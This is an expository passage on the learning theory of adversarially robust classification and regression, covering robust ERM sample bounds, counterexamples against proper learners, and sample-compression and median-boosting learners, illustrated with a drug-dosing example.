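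The pointwise goal needs fewer examples when the distribution is realizable. Robust ERM then returns a function ĥ that is within η of every training label under every perturbation. Use a cover with t = β/2. If ĥ misses by η + β on some example, its representative misses by at least η + β/2 there, but on the training examples the representative never misses by that much. A representative that misses by η + β/2 on a share of more than ε of the population gets through m training examples undetected with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Adding this up over the list shows that

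$$m\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

examples suffice. For the Lipschitz class with β = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 570.

Lipschitz functions do not need robust training for coarse accuracy. If the dosing rules change by at most 0.02 per kilogram and an adversary can shift the recorded weight by up to 1 kg, no prediction moves by more than 0.02, so each rule's robust and ordinary absolute losses differ by at most 0.02. If ordinary ERM comes within ε of the best ordinary loss, it therefore also comes within ε + 0.02 of the best robust loss.

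With more coordinates, the cover stays finite but becomes enormous. On the cube [0,1]ⁿ, (1/t)ⁿ small cubes replace the intervals, and ln N grows in proportion to their number. At t = 0.0125 and n = 10, there are about 10¹⁹ small cubes. Most of this growth comes from the class itself, whose fat-shattering dimension also grows exponentially in n.

Requiring a finite cover over the whole domain is a strong condition. Nondecreasing functions on [0,1] do not have one, because there are infinitely many step functions from 0 to 1 with different thresholds, and any two of them differ by 1 at every input between their thresholds. Any two distinct functions with values 0 and 1 also differ by 1 somewhere, so the only two-valued classes that satisfy the condition are finite.

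### Finitely many perturbations

If each U(x) contains at most k points, m training examples have at most mk perturbed versions in total. Covering H on those points is much easier than covering it everywhere.

The two-valued case is a matter of counting. A class of VC dimension d can label mk points in at most (emk/d)ᵈ ways, provided mk ≥ d (Sauer's lemma). The labels on the perturbed points determine all m robust losses, so the number of patterns of robust losses is no larger. If the robust losses shatter the m examples, all 2ᵐ patterns occur, and therefore

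$$m\;\le\; d\,\log_2\frac{emk}{d}.$$

Since m appears on the right only inside a logarithm, this forces m to be of order d log k. For d = 10 and k = 1,000, the robust losses can shatter at most 153 examples, and for k = 1,000,000 at most 260. Attias (2024), in *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory*, gives this argument and concludes that robust ERM needs on the order of

$$\frac{d\log k}{\varepsilon}\log\frac1\varepsilon+\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\delta
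\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\frac{d\log k+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples in the realizable and agnostic settings respectively.

Before this simple answer was known, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, gave a sample size bound that grew like k log k. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, used an improper learner to reduce the dependence on k to roughly log k. They also asked whether robust ERM could match it, a question the counting argument settles.

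For real-valued functions, Rudelson and Vershynin's covering bound can replace Sauer's lemma. The cover now depends on which inputs are in the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly. The standard remedy is to imagine a second sample of the same size, compare the two averages rather than one average with its expectation, and cover H on the perturbed versions of both samples, which total at most 2mk points. As before, replacing h with its representative changes the robust loss by at most t. If t is a small constant multiple of ε, robust ERM succeeds with a sample of order (log N + log(1/δ))/ε². For a domain of 2mk points, the covering bound depends on k only through logarithmic factors, whose exponents total 1 + θ, where θ is the adjustable exponent in that bound.

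The published bounds for regression grow faster with k. Attias's bounds grow at least in proportion to k and apply to mixtures, in which the learner draws a function at random from a weighted list and the adversary tries to maximise the average loss. For two-valued mixtures, he leaves open whether about d log(k)/ε² examples are enough.

The factor k enters when an analysis treats the robust loss as a maximum of k separate functions, one for each perturbation in U(x). *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) studies such maxima when each function comes from its own class. If each class has fat-shattering dimension at most d at the given scale, the class of maxima has dimension at most of order dk·log²(dk). For affine functions of n coordinates, the exact order is nk·log k (the lower bound assumes n ≥ 4). The factor k is therefore necessary when the k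 functions are chosen independently, as with the affine functions that describe the faces of a polyhedron. In the robust loss, however, the same h produces all k values, and the argument with mk points uses this restriction.

Anyone who relies on the 2018 conference paper should also know about an error in it. The paper claimed that the dimension of a k-fold maximum is at most 2·log(3k) times the sum of the individual dimensions. Its proof marks each function value as high, low or undecided, and then fills in the undecided entries without increasing the VC dimension. Yann Guermeur pointed out that this is not always possible. A small example has five functions on three inputs:

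| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f₄ | ? | 0 | 0 |
| f₅ | 0 | ? | 0 |

As the table stands, no two inputs show all four patterns of 0 and 1. If the question mark in f₄ becomes 0, the class shatters x₁ and x₂, and if it becomes 1, the class shatters x₁ and x₃. Attias and Kontorovich leave the original inequality as an open problem but believe it holds, at least for maxima.

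A finite k can also help when U(x) is infinite, because the robust loss depends only on the largest error over U(x). For example, if dosing rules are nondecreasing and U(70) is the interval from 69 to 71 kg, every rule h satisfies h(69) ≤ h(z) ≤ h(71) for every z in the interval, so its largest error occurs at one of the two ends. The robust loss is therefore the same as if U(70) contained only 69 and 71. With k = 2, robust ERM learns the nondecreasing functions, even though they have no finite cover over the whole domain.

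### Linear predictors under norm-bounded attacks

The same argument works for a linear predictor h(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ when the adversary can change each of n coordinates by up to r. The worst perturbation is at one of the 2ⁿ corners of a cube, so k = 2ⁿ and log k is proportional to n, but a direct calculation gives a much better bound.

Let the adversary add any vector u of norm at most r, in a norm of the modeller's choice. As u varies, ⟨w, u⟩ takes every value between −r‖w‖\* and r‖w‖\*. Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm, defined as the largest value of ⟨w, u⟩ over all u of norm at most 1. The adversary picks the sign that makes the existing error worse, so

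$$\sup_{\|u\|\le r}|\langle w,x+u\rangle-y|\;=\;|\langle w,x\rangle-y|+r\|w\|_*.$$

If the attack has bounded Euclidean (ℓ₂) norm, the dual norm is also Euclidean. If each coordinate of the attack is bounded separately (the ℓ∞ norm), the dual norm is the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. With one coordinate, w = 1/140 and r = 1 kg, the extra term is 1/140 ≈ 0.007, as in the dosing example. Robust ERM for the absolute loss is therefore ordinary regression with a penalty of r‖w‖\* on the weights, which is a convex problem.

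The penalty is the same for every example, so it adds equally to the training loss and the expected loss and cancels in their difference. For absolute error, the gap between training and expected robust loss therefore equals the gap in ordinary regression, whatever the attack norm.

That gap is easy to bound when w and x have Euclidean length at most 1. Standard arguments bound the expected amount by which ERM's training loss understates its true loss by twice the average of

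$$\sup_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\langle w,x_i\rangle=\frac1m\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_ix_i\Big\|_2$$

over independent fair coin flips σᵢ = ±1. This average is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its functions can fit random signs. It is at most 1/√m, by the same coin-flip calculation that gave the fat-shattering dimension of the linear class. The expected robust loss of robust ERM is therefore, on average over samples, within 2/√m of the best, or 0.02 for 10,000 examples, with any number of coordinates.

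Having more coordinates can still raise the best achievable loss. If w has 400 equal weights of 0.05, its Euclidean length is 1 but its ℓ₁ norm is 20. An adversary who changes every coordinate by 0.01 adds 0.2 to the error on every example. Different weights might reduce this added error, but more data will not.

The cancellation is exact only when r is the same for every input, predictions are not cut off at 0 and 1, and the loss is absolute error. For squared error, the robust loss is (|e| + c)² = e² + 2c|e| + c², where e is the ordinary error and c = r‖w‖\*. Only c² cancels, and the middle term adds 2c times the ordinary gap for absolute error. Under an ℓ∞ attack, if the weights have Euclidean length 1, c can be as large as r√n, so the number of coordinates n can now affect the sample size.

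Most published work on linear predictors concerns classification. With labels −1 and 1, a linear classifier's margin is y⟨w, x⟩, and an attack reduces it by r‖w‖\*. The loss is a nonlinear function of the margin, so the penalty no longer cancels. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, bounded the Rademacher complexity of the reduced margins under ℓ∞ attacks. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to attacks in any ℓₐ norm. As Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, restate the result, if the weights have ℓ_b norm at most W, then

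$$\max\Big\{R,\ \frac{rWK}{2\sqrt{2m}}\Big\}\;\le\;R_{\text{robust}}\;\le\;R+\frac{rWK}{2\sqrt m},\qquad K=\max\{n^{1-1/a-1/b},\,1\},$$

where R is the complexity without an adversary.

The extra term comes from the penalty r‖w‖\*, which the random signs multiply by their average. The weight bound allows ‖w‖\* to be at most WK. The average is positive as often as negative and has typical size 1/√m. The penalty increases the supremum over w only when the average is negative, which produces the factor 1/2. The constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of only √2.

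| Attack bounded in | Weights bounded in | K | K for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | ℓ₂ | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ₁ | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ₂ | √n | 100 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | n | 10,000 |

Under ℓ∞ attacks, only a bound on the ℓ₁ norm of the weights avoids dependence on the dimension. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, ℓ₁ regularisation could reduce the adversarial generalisation error, and the gap between training and test error grew with the number of features. But K is finite for finite n, so robust ERM still works with enough data, and only the amount it needs changes.

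### A class of dimension 1 with uncontrolled robust losses

Minimising robust training error can fail when U(x) is infinite, or finite without a common bound on its size, and the functions can jump anywhere inside it. Montasser and colleagues built an example from N inputs x₁, …, x_N, all labelled 1, whose sets U(xᵢ) do not overlap.

The class has one function for each string b of N bits. For every position i with bᵢ = 1, choose a point z(i, b) in U(xᵢ), different from xᵢ and from all the points chosen for other strings. The function h_b equals 0 at these private points and 1 everywhere else. With N = 3 there are 8 functions:

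| b | h_b equals 0 at | Robust loss at x₁ | at x₂ | at x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | z(1,100) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | z(2,010) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | z(3,001) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | z(1,110), z(2,110) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | z(1,101), z(3,101) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | z(2,011), z(3,011) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | z(1,111), z(2,111), z(3,111) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each input has four harmful perturbations, one for each string with a 1 in its position. For general N there are 2ᴺ⁻¹ per input.

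The class has VC dimension 1. It can give either value to a single private point, but it cannot shatter two points. A function h_b equals 0 at two points only if both are its private points. In that case every other function equals 1 at both, so no function gives 0 at one and 1 at the other. But the robust losses shatter all N inputs, because the loss of h_b at xᵢ is bᵢ.

If examples are drawn uniformly from the N inputs, the distribution is realizable, because h₀₀…₀ has zero robust loss. A training sample that contains at most half the inputs requires bᵢ = 0 only for those inputs, so robust ERM may return the function whose string has 1 at every unseen input. This function has zero robust training error, but its robust test error is at least 1/2. For example, if N = 3 and the training sample contains only x₁, robust ERM may return h₀₁₁, which the adversary can fool on two of the three inputs.

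A sample of m examples contains at most m different inputs, so for any given m, a robust ERM of this kind fails on a class with N = 2m. Ordinary test error does not reveal this failure, because every function in the class equals 1 at every unperturbed input and so has zero ordinary error.

This failure depends on how robust ERM breaks ties. If it broke them in favour of strings with few ones, it would return h₀₀…₀ and make no errors. The example rules out uniform convergence and any guarantee that holds for every robust ERM, but it does not yet rule out a learner that chooses from the class more carefully.

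### Defeating every proper learner

To rule out cleverer choices as well, Montasser and colleagues removed the functions that are robust on too many inputs. They take 3m inputs and keep only the strings with exactly m ones, so each remaining function fails on m inputs and is robust on the other 2m. The distribution is uniform over 2m of the inputs, and the learner does not know which 2m. It is still realizable, because the function that fails on exactly the m inputs left out is robust on all the rest.

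The learner sees m examples and must return a function from the class, which means choosing m inputs on which to fail. Suppose all sets of 2m inputs are equally likely. If the learner has seen s ≤ m different inputs, then each of the 3m − s others belongs to the distribution with probability

$$\frac{2m-s}{3m-s}\;\ge\;\frac12 .$$

Failing on inputs the learner has seen would be worse still, because the distribution certainly covers them. On average, at least m/2 of the m failures therefore fall on inputs the distribution covers, so the expected robust error is at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4. For m = 2, there are 6 inputs and 15 functions, each of which fails on two inputs. The distribution covers four inputs, and a learner that has seen two of them can only guess which of the other four inputs it covers.

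The expected error averaged over all these distributions is at least 1/4, so it is at least 1/4 on at least one of them. Montasser and colleagues conclude that on this distribution, the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Because the error cannot exceed 1/2 here, the same calculation improves the lower bound on this probability to 1/3. Adding regularisation or changing the training loss cannot help if the final predictor must come from the class.

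So far the class depends on m, and a larger sample would be enough to learn it. The last step joins the classes for m = 1, 2, 3, … into one, on separate blocks of inputs. Each function from one block is set to 0 at the unperturbed inputs of every other block, so a proper learner gains nothing by using it there. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, because no pair of points receives all four patterns of values. For instance, two unperturbed inputs from different blocks never both receive the value 1. For every sample size m, any proper learner fails on some distribution over block m, so the sample complexity of proper learning is infinite.

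The construction also shows why the bound for finite perturbation sets includes log k. With 3m inputs, each input has fewer than 2³ᵐ⁻¹ harmful perturbations. When m is at most log₂(k)/3, the construction therefore needs no more than k perturbations per input, and no proper learner succeeds with m examples. Only an improper learner can avoid the dependence on k, and Montasser showed that bagging does so.

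It is less clear how often anything like this happens in practice. Schmidt and colleagues observed in 2018 that adversarially trained networks can have low robust training error but much higher robust test error. Montasser and colleagues cite this as reason to suspect that robust error behaves differently from ordinary error. But the class they construct is artificial, and they leave open whether a particular family of neural networks shows the same gap between proper and improper learning. Awasthi and colleagues object that the VC dimension may be the wrong tool for such questions. Classes of infinite VC dimension, such as support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, generalise well when the data have a large margin, and similar margin-based bounds may explain when robust training works.

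Both failures also apply to real-valued learning. A function with values 0 and 1 is also a function with values in [0,1], and the fat-shattering dimension of the combined class is 1 for γ up to 1/2 and 0 above that. When all labels are 1, every robust error is 0 or 1, so the expected robust ℓp loss equals the robust error rate for every finite p. The share of examples with an error of at least η + β also equals that rate, as long as η + β is at most 1. A proper learner that achieved either goal of robust regression for this class would therefore be a proper robust classifier, which cannot exist. As Attias and Hanneke point out, this rules out proper learning only for some non-convex classes, so it does not contradict their proper learner for convex classes. The bit-string class is not convex because the average of two of its functions usually takes the value 1/2 somewhere and so lies outside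 the class.

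## Building a learner from boosting and sample compression

Robust ERM fails on the bit-string class, but the majority vote of any three of its functions is correct everywhere. Each private point belongs to only one function, so at most one of the three votes is wrong at any perturbed input. Montasser and colleagues proved that a suitable vote exists for every class of finite VC dimension. Attias and Hanneke replaced the vote with a median to cover real-valued functions. The combined predictor usually lies outside H, and uniform convergence of the robust loss can fail even inside H, so both proofs instead use sample compression to bound the error on new examples.

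### Why compression can replace uniform convergence

A sample compression scheme consists of two rules. A selection rule picks a few of the m training examples, in order and possibly with repeats, and may add some extra bits. A reconstruction rule turns these examples and bits into a predictor. The size of the scheme is the number of examples plus the number of bits. Threshold classifiers, for instance, have a scheme of size 1: keep the smallest training input with label 1 and predict 1 from there on. (If no training input has label 1, keep nothing and predict 0 everywhere.)

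Suppose a scheme keeps k examples and no bits, and the rebuilt predictor never misses on the training sample. A miss here means an error above the tolerance at some allowed perturbation. Choose any k positions in the sample. The examples at those positions determine a predictor f, and the other m − k examples are independent of f because they played no part in building it. If f misses on a share of more than ε of the population, it gets through those m − k examples without a miss with probability at most

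$$(1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}\;\le\;e^{-\varepsilon(m-k)}.$$

There are mᵏ ways to choose the positions. The probability that any of the resulting predictors is bad but looks perfect is therefore at most mᵏ times this number, which is at most δ if

$$m\;\ge\;k+\frac{k\ln m+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For k = 20, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 3,360 examples are enough. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible predictors and so adds ln 2 to the numerator.

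This argument does not depend on the size of U(x). Once the k examples are fixed, f is a single function that either misses on (x, y) or does not, even if U(x) is infinite. The union bound is over mᵏ predictors instead of all of H.

In the agnostic setting the rebuilt predictor may have a positive training loss. Hoeffding's inequality then replaces the factor (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected robust loss L(f) and the training loss L̂(f) of the rebuilt predictor satisfy

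$$L(f)\;\le\;\frac{m}{m-k}\,\hat L(f)+\sqrt{\frac{k\ln m+\ln(1/\delta)}{2(m-k)}}.$$

The factor m/(m − k) appears because f may do better on the k examples used to build it than on the rest. In the same case as before, making the square root at most 0.05 takes about 44,000 training examples, 13 times as many. If f's training loss is no higher than that of the best function in H, applying Hoeffding's inequality once more, to that function, shows that f's population loss is not much higher than the best in H.

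For real-valued functions it helps to let the rebuilt predictor be slightly worse than the best in H on the training sample. Under squared loss, even the class of constant functions has no exact agnostic scheme of bounded size, as Hanneke, Kontorovich and Sadigurschi (2018), in *Agnostic Sample Compression for Linear Regression*, explain. If the m labels are all 0 or 1, the best constant is the proportion of ones, which can take m + 1 values. A scheme of bounded size can return only a bounded number of different constants on such samples. Rounding the proportion to the nearest multiple of 0.01 removes the problem, since about seven bits can then record it. (Absolute loss needs no rounding here, because the median of the labels is itself one of the labels.)

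### The binary learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues first consider the realizable case with labels −1 and 1, where some function in H makes no errors under any perturbation. Their learner has five steps.

The learner inflates the training sample by adding every allowed perturbation of each input, with the original input's label. The inflated sample may be infinite. A predictor has zero robust error on the original sample exactly when it has zero ordinary error on the inflated one.

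The learner runs robust ERM on every subset of n training examples, where n is a constant multiple of the VC dimension d. This produces a pool of at most (em/n)ⁿ functions, where m is the total number of training examples.

The learner partitions the inflated sample into regions, grouping two perturbed inputs if they have the same label and every function in the pool gives the same prediction at both. A pool of N thresholds, for instance, cuts the line into at most N + 1 intervals on which all predictions are constant. In general, Sauer's lemma applied to the dual class shows that the logarithm of the number of regions is at most of order d·d\*·log(m/d). The learner keeps one representative from each region, because a vote of pool functions that is right at every representative is right on the whole inflated sample.

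Boosting combines predictors that are each right only somewhat more often than chance. It starts with equal weights on the representatives. In each round, it finds a function in the pool with a weighted error below 1/3, then raises the weights of the representatives that this function gets wrong.

For this to work, the pool must contain a function with weighted error below 1/3 for every weighting. Suppose we draw n representatives at random according to the weights. The standard learning guarantee for VC classes implies that, with positive probability, every function in H that fits these n points has weighted error below 1/3, so at least one set of n points has this property. Each point in that set is a perturbation of some training example. The robust ERM trained on those training examples is correct on all their perturbations, so it fits the n points and has weighted error below 1/3. It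 is in the pool, which contains the robust ERM for every subset of that size.

This argument uses uniform convergence only for the ordinary loss on perturbed inputs, so it still works even though uniform convergence fails for the robust loss. After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of representatives, at least 5/9 of the selected functions are right at each representative.

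The majority vote has zero robust training error, and each function in it can be rebuilt from n training examples. But the number of functions grows with log m, and the compression size is of order d²·d\*·log(m/d). Montasser and colleagues therefore sparsify the ensemble by drawing a smaller set of its functions at random. Uniform convergence in the dual class implies that, for some set of order d\* functions, the share of correct votes differs from the full ensemble's by less than 1/18 at every input. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the majority is still right everywhere.

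The final vote consists of about d\* functions with about d examples each. With a compression size of order d·d\*, the realizable bound gives

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}+\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

Since d\* can be exponential in d, this bound can also be exponential in d. It was the best general bound until August 2026, when Montasser removed the factor d\*.

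### Weak predictors for real-valued functions

Robust ERM can fail on a natural class, the functions of bounded variation. Let H contain the functions from [0,1] to [0,1] whose rises and falls add up to at most 1. Take N inputs, all with label 1. For each set b of these inputs, choose a separate point z_b that the adversary can substitute for any input in b. The function that dips to 1/2 at z_b and equals 1 everywhere else belongs to H, since it falls by 1/2 and rises by 1/2. After seeing half of the inputs, robust ERM may return the function that dips at z_b, where b is the set of unseen inputs. The adversary can then cause an error of 1/2 on every unseen input. The median of three such functions with dips at different points equals 1 everywhere.

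Both dimensions of this class are small. Its fat-shattering dimension is ⌊1/(2γ)⌋ + 1, or 11 at γ = 0.05. *Sample Compression for Real-Valued Learners* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and Sadigurschi, 2018) proves that the dual dimension grows only like log(1/γ). At γ = 0.05 it is at most 5. To see this, suppose the inputs shatter k functions, and list the 2ᵏ patterns in the order of their inputs. At least one function switches between high and low at each of the 2ᵏ − 1 steps. Each switch changes the function's value by at least 0.1, so each function can switch at most ten times. So 2ᵏ − 1 ≤ 10k, which fails for k = 6.

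Attias and Hanneke's learner for realizable (η, β)-regression follows the five steps of the binary learner, but boosting real-valued functions needs a suitable definition of a weak predictor. Bounding the average error is not enough. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and a predictor is off by 0.45 on every example. Its average error is 0.45 under any weights, so boosting can reweight the examples forever and get the same predictor each time. A classifier cannot spread its error evenly like this, because each prediction is either right or wrong. Hanneke and colleagues credit Duffy and Helmbold with identifying this obstacle.

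The definition that works is based on how often a predictor misses by more than a set tolerance. A weak but useful predictor is within the tolerance on examples carrying clearly more than half of the total weight, however large its errors on the rest. Here the tolerance is η + β and the required share is 2/3. Simon and Kégl each proposed a definition of this kind. Hanneke and colleagues showed that, for any class of finite fat-shattering dimension, any function in the class that fits a modest random sample is such a predictor.

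Attias and Hanneke take the version they need from Anthony and Bartlett, under the name "generalization from approximate interpolation". Let t be any target function and draw

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{fat}(H,\beta/8)\,\log^2\frac{\mathrm{fat}(H,\beta/8)}{\beta\varepsilon}+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

inputs at random, where C is a universal constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that is within η of t on all n inputs is within η + β of t on a share of at least 1 − ε of the distribution. For a weak predictor ε = δ = 1/3 is enough, so n is of order fat(H, β/8) times a squared logarithm.

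Hanneke and colleagues prove a similar theorem by comparing the sample with an imaginary second one. Suppose some f is within η on all n sampled inputs but misses on more than an ε share of the distribution. If we draw n more inputs, f will probably miss on at least εn/2 of them. We then pair up the two samples and flip an independent fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members. This does not change the distribution of the two samples, but for one fixed function, all the misses end up in the second sample with probability at most 2^(−εn/2). A finite cover of H on the 2n inputs extends this bound to every function in H, as it did for finite perturbation sets, and the slack β accounts for the error of the cover.

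This theorem does not extend to the robust loss. A function robustly within η on the sample need not be robustly within η + β on most of the population. For example, among the functions with one dip, robust ERM chooses one that has zero robust error on the sample and an error of 1/2 on every unseen input. The proof fails at the cover because two functions can be close at all 2n sampled inputs and far apart at a perturbation of one of them.

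The theorem applies to the inflated sample, where each perturbed input counts as a separate example. The rest of the argument is then the same as in the binary case. For any weights on a finite set of perturbed inputs, there are n of them such that every function in H within η of the labels on those n points is within η + β of the labels on at least 2/3 of the total weight. The learner traces these n points back to at most n training examples and runs robust ERM on them with the cutoff fixed at η. Since the distribution is realizable, some function in H is robustly within η on all of these examples, so robust ERM returns such a function, which is a weak predictor.

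**Conflicting labels.** Anthony and Bartlett's theorem assumes one target value per input, but perturbation sets can overlap. In the dosing example, two patients need doses of 0.5 and 0.7, and the adversary can make both their records show 71 kg. Both papers give such a point the label of whichever training example comes first. This is harmless in realizable classification, because a function can be right on both examples under every perturbation only if their labels agree.

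Real-valued labels can differ by almost 2η and still be realizable. If η is slightly above 0.1, a rule that gives 0.6 at 71 kg is within η of both patients' labels. A learner that only has to be within η + β of the first label could return slightly less than 0.4, which is more than 0.3 from the second patient's label. In general, its error on the second example can be almost 3η + β, so the bound that Attias and Hanneke state for every training example does not follow from their inflated sample.

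Keeping both pairs, (71, 0.5) and (71, 0.7), solves this problem. Each pair (z, y) is then an input, which the function maps to h(z) − y, and the target is 0. Subtracting a known label only shifts the reference values, so the fat-shattering dimension stays the same. The differences lie between −1 and 1 rather than 0 and 1, which changes only constants.

### A cover in place of the partition

In the binary case, the pool divides the inflated sample into finitely many regions on which every function's error is constant. With real values this can fail even for a pool of one function, such as h(x) = x, which has a different value at every input. Attias and Hanneke therefore require errors to be close instead of equal. For each pair (z, y) in the inflated sample, they list the errors |h(z) − y| of all h in the pool. They then choose finitely many representatives so that every pair's list is within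 β of some representative's list in every entry.

This is a supremum-norm cover of the dual class on the pool. The pool is finite, so Rudelson and Vershynin's covering bound applies. If M is the number of representatives and P the size of the pool, then

$$\log M\;\lesssim\;\mathrm{fat}^*(H,c\beta)\,\log^2\frac{P}{\beta}.$$

Since P is at most about (m/n)ⁿ, log M grows only polylogarithmically with the number of training examples. Recording several labels for the same z multiplies M by at most a factor of order 1/β, which adds at most O(log(1/β)) to log M.

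### Boosting with a median

Kégl's MedBoost algorithm takes the place of majority-vote boosting. In round t it obtains a weak predictor hₜ, adds up the weight wₜ of the representatives that hₜ hits (those where it is within η + β), and gives hₜ the coefficient

$$\alpha_t=\frac12\ln\frac{(1-\gamma)\,w_t}{(1+\gamma)\,(1-w_t)}.$$

Here γ is the advantage over one half, which is 1/6 for predictors that hit at least 2/3 of the weight. MedBoost then multiplies the weight of each missed representative by exp(αₜ) and the weight of each hit one by exp(−αₜ), and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The final prediction at an input is the median of the values h₁, …, h_T give for it, weighted by their coefficients.

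In an example run with three representatives (a, b and c), η = 0.05 and β = 0.01, a prediction is a hit if its error is at most 0.06.

| Input | Label | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Weighted median | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| b | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| c | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In round 1 all weights are 1/3. The predictor h₁ misses only c, so w₁ = 2/3 and α₁ = ½ ln(10/7) ≈ 0.18. The weight of c rises to 0.42 and the other two fall to 0.29 each. In round 2, h₂ misses only a, so w₂ ≈ 0.71 and α₂ ≈ 0.28. The weights become 0.42 for a, 0.24 for b and 0.34 for c. In round 3, h₃ misses only b, so w₃ ≈ 0.76 and α₃ ≈ 0.41.

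The three coefficients are 21%, 32% and 47% of their total. At a, the predictions in increasing order are 0.20, 0.47 and 0.52, and the weighted median is 0.47, where the running total of the shares passes one half. The predictors that hit have 68% of the coefficient weight at a, 53% at b and 79% at c, and the median is within 0.06 of the label at all three. The weighted average is off by 0.11 at a and 0.17 at b, because a single bad prediction can change it a lot.

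The 53% at b is a slim majority, and the later steps need a larger one. Kégl's analysis bounds the share of representatives at which the hitting predictors have at most 7/12 of the total predictor weight. When every weak predictor hits representatives carrying at least 2/3 of the weight in its round, this bound shrinks by a factor of at least e^0.015 per round. Once the bound is below 1/M, where M is the number of representatives, the hitting predictors have more than 7/12 of the predictor weight at every representative. This takes about 66·ln M rounds, or about 460 for 1,000 representatives.

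The guarantee then extends from the representatives to the whole inflated sample. For any perturbed input z with label y, each predictor's error at z differs from its error at the representative by at most β. Predictors that together hold more than 7/12 of the weight are therefore within η + 2β of y at z. The weighted median is also within η + 2β of y, because it cannot lie outside an interval that contains more than half of the weight.

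Attias and Hanneke instead compare the median of the signed errors at z with the median at the representative, but a cover of absolute errors does not justify this comparison. For example, three predictors with errors −0.5, 0 and 0.5 at one point and 0.5, 0 and 0.5 at another have the same absolute errors at both points, but the median error is 0 at the first and 0.5 at the second. Their conclusion still holds because, after boosting, predictors with small errors have more than half of the weight, which rules out cases like this.

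### Thinning the ensemble

The ensemble has about log M members, which grows with m. Hanneke and colleagues reduce it by drawing k predictors at random, with probabilities proportional to their coefficients, and taking the ordinary median. At a fixed z, each draw hits with probability above 7/12, so by Hoeffding's inequality half or more of the draws miss with probability at most e^(−k/72). To cover every z at once, they apply the covering bound to the dual class on the k drawn predictors. The logarithm of this bound is of order fat\*(H, cβ)·log²(k/β), which does not depend on m. The sampling therefore has a good chance of success for some k of order fat\*(H, cβ)·log²(fat\*(H, cβ)/β), and the learner repeats it until it succeeds.

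The learner should accept a draw of k predictors if, for every training example x and every z in U(x), fewer than k/2 of them miss at z. The pseudocode of Attias and Hanneke instead counts the predictors that miss anywhere in U(x), and this test can reject every draw. In the bit-string class, robust ERM may return functions that fail at a private point of every example outside their own training subset. If each subset contains fewer than half of the training examples, then for some example x at least half of the drawn functions fail somewhere in U(x). The median is still right at every point, because the failures occur at different private points.

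### The sample size, factor by factor

The final median consists of k predictors, and n training examples rebuild each of them. The compression size is therefore about k·n, and the realizable bound gives the theorem of Attias and Hanneke:

$$m=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{fat}(H,c\beta)\,\mathrm{fat}^*(H,c\beta)}{\varepsilon}+\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\delta\right),$$

where c is a universal constant and Õ hides logarithmic factors.

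By the interpolation theorem, the factor fat(H, cβ) is the number of examples that one weak predictor needs. The factor fat\*(H, cβ) is the number of predictors left after thinning. The division by ε comes from the compression bound, since a predictor that misses on more than a fraction ε of the population is unlikely to avoid a miss on about 1/ε further examples. The factor is 1/ε rather than 1/ε² because the median never misses on the training sample.

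Both dimensions depend on β but not on ε, because each weak predictor has to succeed on only 2/3 of the weight, however small ε is. Boosting then combines the weak predictors into an accurate one. A hospital that wants to lower the share of badly dosed patients from 2% to 1% needs about twice as many examples. If it wants a smaller β instead, both dimensions may grow.

The constant c can matter a great deal. In Attias and Hanneke's analysis the total slack is 5β, so a learner with total slack β must run each step with β/5. The interpolation theorem then uses the dimension at β/40. For functions of bounded variation and β = 0.1, that scale is 0.0025, where the fat-shattering dimension is 201, compared with 6 at scale 0.1. The theorem shows how the sample size depends on the class and the accuracy, but it is a poor guide to how much data a particular application needs.

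### From realizable to agnostic

In the agnostic version, the best function in H may miss on a positive share p of the population. Attias and Hanneke adapt a reduction that David, Moran and Yehudayoff introduced for ordinary classification and Montasser and colleagues applied to robust classification. One call to robust ERM finds a function that is robustly within η on as many training examples as possible. Let S′ be the set of these examples. If this function misses on 40 of 1,000 training examples, S′ contains the other 960.

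The realizable learner applies to S′ because a single function in H fits all of it. Let Λ be the number of examples it needs for ε = δ = 1/3. For any weights on S′, there are Λ examples in S′ from which the learner outputs a predictor that is robustly within η + β on at least 2/3 of the weight. MedBoost combines about log m such predictors, each itself a median.

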